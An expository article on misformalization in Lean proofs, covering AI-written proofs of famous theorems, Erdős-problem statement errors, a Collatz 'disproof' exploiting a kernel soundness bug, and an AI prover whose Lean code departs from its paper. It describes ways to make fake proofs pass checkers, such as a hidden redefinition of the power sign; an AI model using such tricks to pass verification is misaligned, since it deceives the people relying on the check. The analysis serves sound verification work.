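# When a machine-checked proof proves the wrong statement: misformalization in mathematics and in ethics

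## What a proof checker certifies

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step of each proof. Mahboubi (2016), in *Machine-checked mathematics*, describes such programs as tools for building digital libraries of formalized mathematics. Once the program accepts a proof, nobody needs to check it for gaps. But the program cannot check whether the formal statement being proved means what its author had in mind. A misformalization is a formal statement or definition that passes the checker but does not mean what its author intended. The problem is as old as formal proof, but it has become more pressing now that AI systems write formal proofs too long for any person to read. It also arises outside mathematics, where philosophers and computer scientists express moral claims in formal languages and use computers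 to work out the consequences.

Lean is the proof assistant behind the best-known recent results. Microsoft developed it in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, and mathematicians soon adopted it, as the Hindustan Times recounts in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

### A theorem in five lines

The article *Lean (proof assistant)* on Kris Yotam's wiki contains a complete theorem that is short enough to read aloud:

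```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The top line names the theorem `and_swap` and introduces two arbitrary propositions, p and q. The claim, between the second colon and `:=`, is that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold. Everything after `by` is the proof. `intro h` means "suppose that p and q hold, and call this assumption h". That leaves "q and p" to prove, which `apply And.intro` splits into two goals, q and then p. `exact h.right` proves q with the right half of h, and `exact h.left` proves p with the left half.

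The same article proves the theorem again in a single line, `fun ⟨hp, hq⟩ => ⟨hq, hp⟩`, a function that takes a proof of p paired with a proof of q and returns the pair in the opposite order. In Lean, a proof is an object like this one, and commands such as `intro` and `apply` are instructions for building it. Another version uses an automatic procedure to find the whole proof. All these proofs establish the same statement, which comes before `:=`, so a reader who only wants to know what was proved can stop there.

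Lean's kernel is a small program that certifies a proof by checking the finished proof object against the rules of Lean's logic. Mistakes in the commands, the automatic search or any AI system that wrote the proof do no harm, because the kernel rejects a proof object that breaks a rule. Designers keep kernels small so that people can read them. The kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*. A kernel may still contain a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of something false. Programmers have therefore written several versions of Lean's kernel in different languages, since the same bug is unlikely to appear in each.

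Every proof also starts from axioms, which the kernel takes as given. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists Lean's three standard axioms as `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. Roughly, they mean that two propositions that imply each other are equal, that one may treat equivalent objects as a single object, and that one may pick an element from any nonempty collection. Mathematicians use all three without comment. An author can add further axioms, or leave the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing, so a careful reader has Lean list what a theorem depends on.

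A formal statement also depends on the definitions it uses. Even `p ∧ q` is notation for `And p q`, and Lean's core library defines `And` as a pair of proofs. Most statements rest on many more layers of definitions. Most people take these from Mathlib, the community's shared library, rather than write their own. According to Lean's website, Mathlib has over a million lines covering algebra, analysis, topology, probability and computer science.

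A joke in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the record of the Lean community's discussion forum, shows this dependence. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Jireh Loreaux, a Lean user, posted a few lines of code that seemed to prove it. An instruction above the theorem gave the power sign a new default meaning, under which every number raised to any power equals 1. The equation then becomes 1 + 1 = 1, which is false, so the theorem follows immediately, even though the line that states it still looks like Fermat's claim. Loreaux suggested that a user could bury such an instruction in 500 files of code.

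### Is it a theorem, and what theorem is it?

When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies only that the proof object derives the formal statement, with every definition in it unfolded, from the axioms used, by the rules of Lean's logic. Loreaux's theorem meets this standard just as fully as `and_swap` does.

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, the computer scientist Robert Pollack (1997) imagines that someone hands over computer files and announces a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He splits the problem of whether the files give anyone a reason to believe the theorem into two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the files contain a derivation in the given formal system. A machine can answer this because it is a formal question. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the derived formula means what its author claims. Pollack argues that no machine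 can answer this, because it requires comparing a formula with an informal claim, so a person has to rely on their own understanding.

People usually worried most about whether the checking program could be trusted, and Pollack thought they sometimes overlooked the question of what the proved statement meant. To address the worry about the program, he proposed rechecking the proof with a simple, independent checker whose code people can read and understand. This was also his reply to Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis, who had argued in 1979 that one can only believe a machine-checked proof blindly or not at all. Independent checkers let a community build confidence in a formal proof gradually, much as it does with an ordinary one.

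Pollack's main observation about meaning is that the reader has to read much less than the whole proof. The reader needs the assumptions the proof relies on, the formal statement, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. Lemmas and definitions that occur only inside the proof don't need to be read, because the kernel has checked that the proof uses them correctly. Even if one of them is oddly named or oddly conceived, the final theorem is unaffected.

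Pollack concluded that understanding a formal statement is no harder than understanding the statement of a conventional theorem, which every reader of mathematics has to do anyway. This seems right for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose formal version hardly differs from the informal one. It is less obviously right when a statement rests on many layers of definitions and those definitions involve choices that the ordinary wording hides. Pollack hoped shared libraries would help in such cases. If many mathematicians use the same definitions for years, others can grow confident that the definitions mean what they should, though this evidence is weaker than proof.

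### Proofs that nobody reads

Pollack's example was imaginary until August 2026, when Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives its length as 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib. The technical account, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, counts 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 supporting lemmas. Humans wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a community effort since 2024 to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code and ran the standard checks himself, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

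This was autoformalization, the translation of ordinary-language mathematics into a formal language by an AI system. It has become routine enough that the blog Computational Complexity (2026) compared writing Lean with writing Python, since people can now leave either to an AI. How much can go wrong depends on what the AI system translates. A human had fixed the goal in the Fermat run, so a mistaken lemma could waste the agents' time but could not spoil the result. Claude agents caught several false statements early by checking one another's work. Someone who later borrows a lemma from the same 13 million lines is less well protected. Anthropic notes that the code proves Mazur's theorem, one of the deep results on which the argument rests, only in the special cases that Fermat needs, so someone who relied on the theorem's name would expect more than the code proves. The kernel gives no protection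 against a wrong main statement when an AI system writes both the statement and the proof.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for a complex number s with real part above 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and extends in exactly one smooth way to every other complex number except s = 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the "trivial" zeros. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its other zeros have real part 1/2, a claim closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. MathWorld's *Riemann Hypothesis* gives the proof's size as 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

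There was no ordinary paper to read instead of the Lean code. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge conceding that the code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Michael Rubinstein soon drafted an exposition for human readers, but according to MathWorld it takes its key arithmetic estimates from the Lean code. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau's group published a rewrite whose compact edition has 76,149 lines. There are now proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that differ in length by a factor of more than two hundred but end in the same short statement.

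On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reprinted in *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). They listed four conditions: the formal statement is correct, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Machines can check the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. To check that the code proved the right statement, the community wrote a small file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib, and two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to it. This comparison would expose a trick like Loreaux's, because the hidden instruction would not affect the separate file.

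Pollack had predicted in a footnote that once mathematicians share accepted formal definitions, nobody will need to ask whether a given string of symbols is really Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib already contained an accepted formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The statement also had to be correct, and as evidence that it was, the communities cited careful vetting by experts in Lean and in number theory.

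### Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, clause by clause

The string had a casual start. A contributor was adding two properties of the zeta function to Mathlib and included the hypothesis as well, "just for fun", according to the note on the change, *feat (number_theory/zeta_function): relate to Dirichlet series*. It belongs to a larger effort to formalize the theory of the zeta function and its relatives in Mathlib, on which Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, report. Google DeepMind's *Riemann Hypothesis and its generalizations*, a page in a collection of formally stated conjectures, quotes the definition. It has five parts, and arrows that mean "implies" join the last four:

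- `∀ (s : ℂ)`: take any complex number s.
- `riemannZeta s = 0`: suppose that the zeta function is zero at s,
- `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`: that no natural number n makes s equal to −2(n + 1),
- `s ≠ 1`: and that s is not 1.
- `s.re = 1 / 2`: then the real part of s is one half.

Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so −2(n + 1) takes the values −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are exactly the trivial zeros. The fraction in the last line is the real number one half because `s.re` is a real number. With natural numbers, 1 / 2 would be 0 because Lean rounds the quotient down.

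The clause `s ≠ 1` looks unnecessary because the zeta function is undefined at 1 in ordinary mathematics. But a Lean function must return a value for every input, so the library assigns an arbitrary "junk" value where a function is normally undefined. If the junk value at 1 were 0 and the clause were missing, s = 1 would count as a nontrivial zero with real part 1, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would be false even if Riemann's conjecture were true.

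One can work out what the value is. Mathlib starts from a function Λ₀ that is smooth everywhere, and sets

Λ(s) = Λ₀(s) − 1/s − 1/(1 − s).

Away from s = 0, it then obtains zeta by dividing Λ(s) by π^(−s/2) Γ(s/2), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. At s = 1 the divisor equals 1, and the last term of Λ is 1/0, which Lean evaluates as 0. The value of zeta there is therefore Λ₀(1) − 1, which equals (γ − log 4π)/2, or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Since this value is not zero, the statement would mean the same without the clause. But readers couldn't tell that from the statement alone, and with the clause they don't need to do the calculation.

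A reader must still trust the definitions behind the statement. It uses natural numbers, complex numbers and the real numbers inside them, along with equality, arithmetic, the real part, and a conversion that Lean silently inserts to turn the natural number n into a complex number. Most of Mathlib's number theory and analysis uses these notions, so a mistake in one of them would probably have broken many other theorems by now. `riemannZeta` needs more care, because its definition goes through Λ and Λ₀ to a more general family of functions and an integral transform, and few readers would recognise the zeta function there.

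Mathlib's *Definition of the Riemann zeta function* proves that `riemannZeta` equals the familiar infinite sum wherever the real part of s exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard result of complex analysis, these two properties determine its value at every point other than 1, and the statement being checked excludes that point with the clause `s ≠ 1`. A reader can therefore skip the construction of `riemannZeta` and check only what the two theorems state, which requires the ordinary notions of a power, an infinite sum and a derivative.

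Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis is about as favourable a case as there is, because the conjecture is famous, the statement is one line long, experts wrote it, it has had years of scrutiny, and theorems pin down its one difficult definition. The extended Riemann hypothesis is easier to misstate. It makes the same claim, still unproven, about the Dedekind zeta functions, which generalise Riemann's to other number systems. Google DeepMind's collection deliberately omits it. Mathlib so far defines the Dedekind zeta function only by its infinite sum, and where the sum fails to converge, Lean returns the junk value 0. Each such point then counts as a zero, and most of them are far from the line where the real part is 1/2. Substituting the Dedekind function into Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis would therefore produce a plausible-looking statement that is provably false, and refuting it would have no bearing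 on the open problem.

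## Misformalization and the failures it is confused with

The Erdős Problems website collects more than 1,100 questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Number 480, which Fan Chung and Ron Graham solved, involves two whole numbers, m and n. Whoever wrote the problem out in Lean mistakenly required m to be nonzero instead of n. The mathematician Boris Alexeev reports in *Formalization of Erdős problems* that the mistake was discovered when Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic that writes its proofs in Lean, found a counterexample to the Lean version. The counterexample was valid, but it refuted the mistaken statement rather than the intended one.

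This is a clear case of misformalization. A misformalization is a formal statement, or a definition it depends on, that the proof assistant accepts as well formed but that does not express the intended statement. "Accepts" means only that Lean can parse and type-check the code. No proof has to exist, so a file of open conjectures can contain misformalizations.

A formal statement can be true and still be a misformalization. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, imagine an AI system that has to translate "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and instead writes the Lean for "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Both sentences are true and Lean will accept a proof of either, but the translation is wrong. The same code would be correct if someone had asked for the theorem about primes. So a formal statement can only be a misformalization of a particular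 claim, and a reader who doesn't know which claim the code was meant to express can't be sure that it is a misformalization.

Misformalization is only one reason a machine-checked proof can deliver less than people expected. The checker may have a bug, the procedure around the checker may have a gap, the text that someone formalized may itself have been faulty, or the formal proof may differ from the one people are reading. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and most of the remedies do nothing about misformalization.

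### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published Lean code, written with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the conjecture false. The code contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a copy of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. But the proof was worthless because it exploited a soundness bug, a missing check in the kernel. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, who started the Lean project. De Moura calls the bug a programming error, not a hole in the theory behind Lean,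 and nobody writing ordinary Lean would have run into it by accident.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of `False`, the proposition that should have no proof, and reported the bug. Anything follows from `False`, so the same trick would have proved the Collatz conjecture as easily as it refuted it. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour. Joachim Breitner reviewed and improved it, and corrected versions of Lean came out the same day. According to the release note from Lean (2026), the trick worked even against Comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs whose authors may be dishonest.

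According to a comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post about a wager, Kumar had found the bug and used it "cheekily" to publicise his company, which relies on a rival proof checker that has itself been formally verified. The commenter adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, Claude included, could see that it was fake. In the wager, the commenter is betting that a fake of this sort will get past both human and AI reviewers within a year.

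The case also tests whether using several independent checkers protects against a bug in any one of them. Nanoda accepted Kumar's proof too, but only in an out-of-date copy. The proof relied on a different bug in each program, and nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week before anyone reported Lean's. De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided that people keep both programs current. Independence matters more than the number of checkers. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its programmers had copied the relevant part of the kernel's design.

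People have found more such bugs since they began looking for them with AI. Six days before the Collatz fix, Lean (2026) repaired a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The September release of Lean (2026) repaired three more, found through adversarial testing with AI. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

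By every account, Kumar's formal statement correctly expressed the negation of the Collatz conjecture, but he had no valid derivation of it. In a misformalization, the derivation is valid but the statement is wrong. Every correct checker will accept the proof, so rechecking it with nanoda won't reveal the error. A soundness bug casts some doubt on every theorem in the system, but once someone has repaired it, people can run the valid proofs through the new kernel, and they should pass unchanged. A misformalized theorem stays proved, so somebody has to notice that it is the wrong theorem, correct the statement, and then usually find a new proof.

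A bad proof can also get through when the kernel works correctly, if the procedure that runs the kernel and reports its result has a loophole.

### Erdős problem 124

One Friday night in November 2025, Alexeev picked several open Erdős problems by hand and ran Aristotle on them overnight. He woke to an email reporting that it had solved problem 124. The Lean statement of that problem came from Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures.

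The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be written as a sum of powers of given bases, with no power of any one base used twice. The bases must be different and at least 3, and the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. With these bases, for example, 60 = (27 + 9) + 16 + (7 + 1).

In this form the answer is yes, and the proof is short. It uses a known result, Brown's criterion, about lists of whole numbers that start with 1 and never decrease. If no entry exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries, using each at most once. To apply this, put the powers of all the bases in order, including the 1 that each base contributes as its zeroth power, and take any entry x. The powers of d below x are 1, d, d² and so on up to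 some d^(m−1), and they add up to

(d^m − 1)/(d − 1).

Since d^m is at least x, this is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Summing over all the bases gives at least (x − 1) times the sum of the fractions 1/(d − 1), and that sum is at least 1 by assumption. So the entries before x add up to at least x − 1, and the criterion applies.

*Complete sequences of sets of integer powers* (Burr, Erdős and colleagues, 1996) posed a harder problem, which allows only the powers from dᵏ upward, for some k of at least 1, and requires that the bases have no common factor. Without the second condition, the bases could all be even, and then every sum would be even too. The first condition excludes the 1s, which lowers the total of the earlier entries by one for each base, so the short proof fails when the fractions add up to exactly 1. Erdős left out both restrictions when he restated the problem in two collections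 published in 1997, shortly after his death, and Aristotle proved that version.

Reactions to the result differed mostly in emphasis. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean forum, Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, accepted that Aristotle had correctly solved a problem that Erdős had asked in at least one source. But he thought it was only as hard as a mathematics competition problem, and might even have appeared in a competition. He doubted that anyone had seriously tried it in the thirty years it had been "open", and said he had simply typed it into the website and moved on. Terence Tao saw the episode as an example of how AI tools can now solve problems that are unexpectedly easy because of a technical flaw in their description. Here the flaw was that Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis in two papers out of three. Alexeev agreed that Erdős had probably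 intended a different formulation, but he thought the proof was beautiful enough to suit an Erdős problem, however simple it was.

Alexeev suggests that the Lean statement of Problem 124 "might" be a high-level misformalization, meaning one in which a human mathematician has overlooked something. The other kinds he has met are low-level slips, like the one in Problem 480, and missing hypotheses. Kevin Buzzard's attitude also supports calling the statement a misformalization, since he wanted to know that it faithfully represented Erdős's idea before anyone got excited. Bloom's standard was looser, since for him it was enough that Erdős had asked the question in print.

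Buzzard's standard is hard to apply here because nobody can ask Erdős what his idea was, and the evidence is thin. Bloom thought it possible that Erdős knew the easy argument, had the harder question in mind and miswrote it, but he called this pure speculation. He also found it strange that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, and took this as weak evidence that its four authors had missed it. If they had, Erdős may have meant exactly what he printed in 1997, and the Lean statement would then be faithful to both his wording and his intent.

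It may be more useful to ask what competent readers took the text to claim. In another of Alexeev's cases, Problem 56, Rudolf Ahlswede and Levon Khachatrian refuted the conjecture in 1994 with a counterexample in which one parameter equals 212. When Alexeev tried to formalize their proof, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with parameters as small as 2. The conjecture needed a hypothesis that the text had left more or less implicit. Ahlswede and Khachatrian must have assumed that hypothesis, or they would have had no reason to go as far as 212. A Lean version without it is a misformalization, even though it follows the printed words, because it misses what the mathematicians who worked on the problem understood by them. There is no comparable sign that readers of the 1997 collections supplied the restrictions missing from Problem 124.

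On this view, the Lean statement of 124 faithfully rendered a faulty text. A line-by-line comparison with what Erdős printed in 1997 would have found nothing to correct, so the repair had to begin with the English. The website has since reworded the problem. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124* now contains separate Lean statements of the two versions. It credits the easier one to Alexeev using Aristotle and attributes the other, which still seemed to be open when Alexeev wrote, to the 1996 paper. Anyone who read that an AI had solved a thirty-year-old problem and assumed it was the harder one was misled, just as a misformalization would have misled them. But a faulty source is a different mistake, made by a different person, and more care in writing the Lean would not have prevented it.

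### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

Suppose a student claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, arguing that it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative. The claim is true, but both steps of the argument are wrong. The polynomial equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. Bastounis and colleagues gave this argument to ChatGPT-6 and asked for a version in Lean. The chatbot found the correct factorization and returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. A student who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would conclude that the original argument was correct.

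Bastounis and colleagues think something similar may have happened on a much larger scale. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the million-dollar problems the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000 is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that solutions can "blow up" in a finite time. It published a 166-page paper with Lean files that it described as formalizations of the paper's results. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but found the paper very hard to read, so it was natural to hope that Lean had at least settled whether the paper was right.

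Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found that they differ. Their first example is Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions of two variables that repeat with period 1 in each. Let N be differentiation in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). For any smooth function F with average zero, there is exactly one smooth function with average zero that N turns into F, written N⁻¹F. Equation (8.19) bounds the derivatives of N⁻¹F up to order m by a constant times the size of F and its derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean files needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

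The difference comes from how the two proofs add up a series. One can write F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, with larger |k| for faster oscillation. Taking m derivatives multiplies the height of a wave by up to about |k|^m. Undoing N can add another factor of |k|, because it means dividing by a number that may be as small as about 1/|k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the heights of its waves shrink at least as fast as |k|^(−m−4). The terms of the series then shrink like |k|^(−3), and in two dimensions the sum of such terms over all k is finite, which gives the paper's bound. The Lean proof instead uses an existing lemma that requires four derivatives to make the terms shrink like |k|^(−4). The other two steps require m + 1 more, for a total of m + 5.

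The paper's estimate is the stronger of the two because it assumes less about F. It also looks right, since the argument is short enough to follow by hand, but Lean has checked only the weaker estimate. Bastounis and colleagues found the same extra derivative in several related Lean theorems.

In their second example the two proofs part ways altogether. At one point the paper has to show that two solutions of the equations are the same. It takes w, the difference between their velocities, and π, the difference between their pressures, and it needs to limit how much π contributes near the edge of a large ball whose radius is proportional to R. Write A for the size of the gradient of w in this region and B for the size of w itself, each measured in a suitable way, and let C be a constant that does not depend on R. The paper's bound (10.19) is

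(C/R) × [(B + 1) B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)],

while the nearest bound in Lean is

C × [(B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)].

The final terms agree when multiplied out, but A appears only in the Lean bound. The paper's inequality between A and B bounds B in terms of A, which is the wrong direction for eliminating A. So (10.19) does not follow from what Lean checked.

The two bounds also have different proofs. Both proofs recover the pressure from the velocities using Riesz transforms, which are standard operations in the analysis of waves. The paper cites a theorem that limits how much these transforms can enlarge a function, with size measured by averaging the function's 3/2 power. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by moving the transforms onto the other factor in the integral and measuring size by averaging squares, where the corresponding fact is much easier to prove. This change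 requires one derivative of w, which introduces A.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute such cases to how the AI system works. It starts with a formal statement and a written proof, then keeps revising its Lean code, using the written proof as a guide, until Lean accepts the code. Nothing in this process tests whether the code still follows the written proof. If a written step is wrong or awkward to express in Lean, the system does best by proving the theorem another way. This makes it good at proving theorems but poor at checking written proofs.

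None of this affects the theorem because, as Pollack observed, a reader can ignore the lemmas inside a checked proof, so they need not match the ones in the paper. Anders Hansen, one of the three authors, believes the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

The paper's own proof of the theorem remains unverified. A mathematician who borrows (8.19) or (10.19) for another purpose can't rely on the Lean code to support them, and neither can one who studies the 166 pages to learn why fluids can blow up. Bastounis and colleagues are careful not to allege any error in the paper. They worked through only two examples in detail, with ChatGPT-6 helping to point out the differences, but two are enough to show that the code departs from the paper in places, so nobody can assume without checking that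 it follows the paper elsewhere. Checking is also slow. The German radio station Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that the team spent two weeks on detailed checking before the mismatch emerged.

Whether this is misformalization depends on what the Lean code is supposed to formalize. If it is supposed to formalize the main theorem, and Hansen is right about the final statement, then there is no misformalization. If someone presents the Lean theorem with m + 5 as the formal version of Lemma 8.6, then it meets the definition of misformalization, because the code is well formed and true but states something weaker than the text. OpenAI describes its files as formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, which could mean either. The mismatch in the method of proof is a separate matter, because using a different valid proof doesn't change what a statement means.

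Bastounis and colleagues distinguish getting a formal proof of a theorem from the far harder task of translating a whole text faithfully, lemma by lemma. They argue that no algorithm can do the latter in general, and Lean experts soon complained about Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks. In *Unit*, Thierry Coquand (2026) takes up their point and offers partial help, a proof checker that reports which definitions it had to open at each step. A reader can compare this report with the steps of the written proof and look more closely at any unexplained entry. Coquand acknowledges that a formal proof could produce a matching report and still make a different argument.

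Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy, and the Hindustan Times quotes the company's explanation that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That may well be true, and if so, nobody has yet checked the proof in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues ask that it be peer reviewed like any other proof.

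## How formal statements and definitions come to mean something else

The mistake in Erdős problem 480 was an m where there should have been an n. Many misformalizations are just as small, and the same few kinds keep recurring. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, collected examples of most of them from five benchmarks, which are sets of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes Google DeepMind's collection, sorts the errors by origin. Someone may misjudge how Lean parses a piece of notation, forget how Lean represents numbers and operations, or mistranslate the text. The text itself may leave a convention unstated, or people may have introduced a typo while copying the problem from one another. In *FormalRx* (2026), an AI model inserts a chosen error into a correct Lean statement, and the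 altered statement still compiles.

An error's effect on a theorem depends on where it occurs. Omitting a hypothesis makes the theorem stronger, because its conclusion now has to hold in cases the author meant to exclude, and it may be false in some of them. Omitting part of the conclusion makes the theorem weaker and usually easier to prove. Only omissions from the conclusion fit Ammanamanchi and colleagues' general description of omissions as leaving a weaker, easier statement.

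### Missing pieces

Exercise 3.8 in Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook is about a linear map T from a finite-dimensional vector space V to another space W. The null space of T consists of the vectors that T sends to zero. The exercise is to find a subspace U of V that shares only the zero vector with the null space, and on which T takes every value it takes on V. The Lean version in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate problems, omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the result fails without it.

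The Lean theorem is true and more general than the exercise, so anyone who proves it has also done the exercise. To prove it, extend a basis of the null space to a basis of V, and let U be the span of the added vectors. Every v in V is then a sum u + k, with u in U and k in the null space, so T(v) = T(u), and T has the same image on U as on V. If V is infinite-dimensional, extending the basis requires the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms.

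A missing hypothesis did more damage in a problem from the 1991 Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad. Given 997 points in the plane, join every two of them with a segment and colour its midpoint red, then show that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version, in the benchmark CombiBench, introduced the points like this:

`points : Fin 997 → ℝ × ℝ`

The function `points` gives a pair of coordinates to each of the labels 0 to 996. It can give every label the same coordinates, and then there is only one red point and the Lean statement is false. The corrected version adds `Function.Injective points`, which requires different labels to get different points.

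The early version also contained an error that made the statement easier to prove. It took the midpoint of every pair of labels, including each label paired with itself, so all the original points counted as red too. Suppose the points lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, ..., 997. Pairs of distinct points then have exactly 1,991 midpoints, which are the halves of the whole numbers from 3 to 1,993. Pairing points with themselves adds the two ends of the line, 1 and 997, for a total of 1,993. Adding only the hypothesis that the points are distinct would therefore have made the theorem true but slightly too easy.

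Omissions from the conclusion are harder to notice because the result is often a perfectly good theorem. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for a proof that

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0

when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, and then asks when equality occurs. Several versions of miniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, contain only the inequality. Harmonic's version adds that the expression equals 0 exactly when a = b and b = c. A prover that solves the shorter version gets credit for a problem it has only half solved. Something similar happened to Problem 6 of the 1981 IMO, which defines a function f by three rules and asks for the value of f(4, 1981). The Lean version asks for a proof that f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y) + 3) − 3, which is a useful step towards the answer but not the answer.

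Conditions can also go missing from inside a claim that something exists. One ProofNet exercise concerns a group with 312 elements, a group being a set with an operation that behaves like multiplication and that one can always undo. For a prime p, a Sylow p-subgroup is a largest possible subgroup whose size is a power of p. The exercise is to prove that for some prime p dividing 312, the group has a Sylow p-subgroup that is normal, a symmetry condition. Since 312 = 8 × 3 × 13, a standard counting argument shows that there is only one Sylow subgroup of size 13, which makes it normal. The Lean conclusion was:

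`∃ (p : Nat) (P : Sylow p G), P.Normal`

This means that the group has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some natural number p. The number 1 always works, because a Sylow 1-subgroup contains only the identity element and is therefore normal. Requiring p to be prime would not be enough. The prime 5 doesn't divide 312, the order of the group, so the Sylow 5-subgroup also contains only the identity. The theorem is trivial unless p is required both to be prime and to divide 312.

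### Swapped and hidden quantifiers

A function f is continuous at a if one can keep f(x) as close as one likes to f(a) by keeping x close enough to a. In Lean, this is:

`∀ ε > 0, ∃ δ > 0, ∀ x, |x - a| < δ → |f x - f a| < ε`

A function f is continuous at a if for every error ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0, which may depend on ε, such that f(x) is within ε of f(a) whenever x is within δ of a. If the formal statement begins `∃ δ > 0, ∀ ε > 0` instead, a single distance has to work for every error. Within that distance, f(x) differs from f(a) by less than every positive number, so it equals f(a). The formula now means that f is constant near a, which isn't true even of f(x) = x. With this change, a theorem concluding that some function is continuous would probably become false, while a theorem assuming continuity would become weaker because it would cover far fewer functions.

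Lean also has quantifiers that a reader can easily miss. A variable listed before the colon in a theorem stands for an arbitrary value, as if the statement began with "for every". ProverBench, another of the audited benchmarks, contains a problem about the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Its text gives the general solution as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. Each solution should come from some n, but the Lean version lists `(n : ℕ)` before the colon, so every solution has to match every power of 2 + √3 at once, which is impossible. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also found that the Lean version omits the condition u = y − 2x and that the text swaps x and u. Substituting u = y − 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, so the left side of the general solution should be u + x√3.

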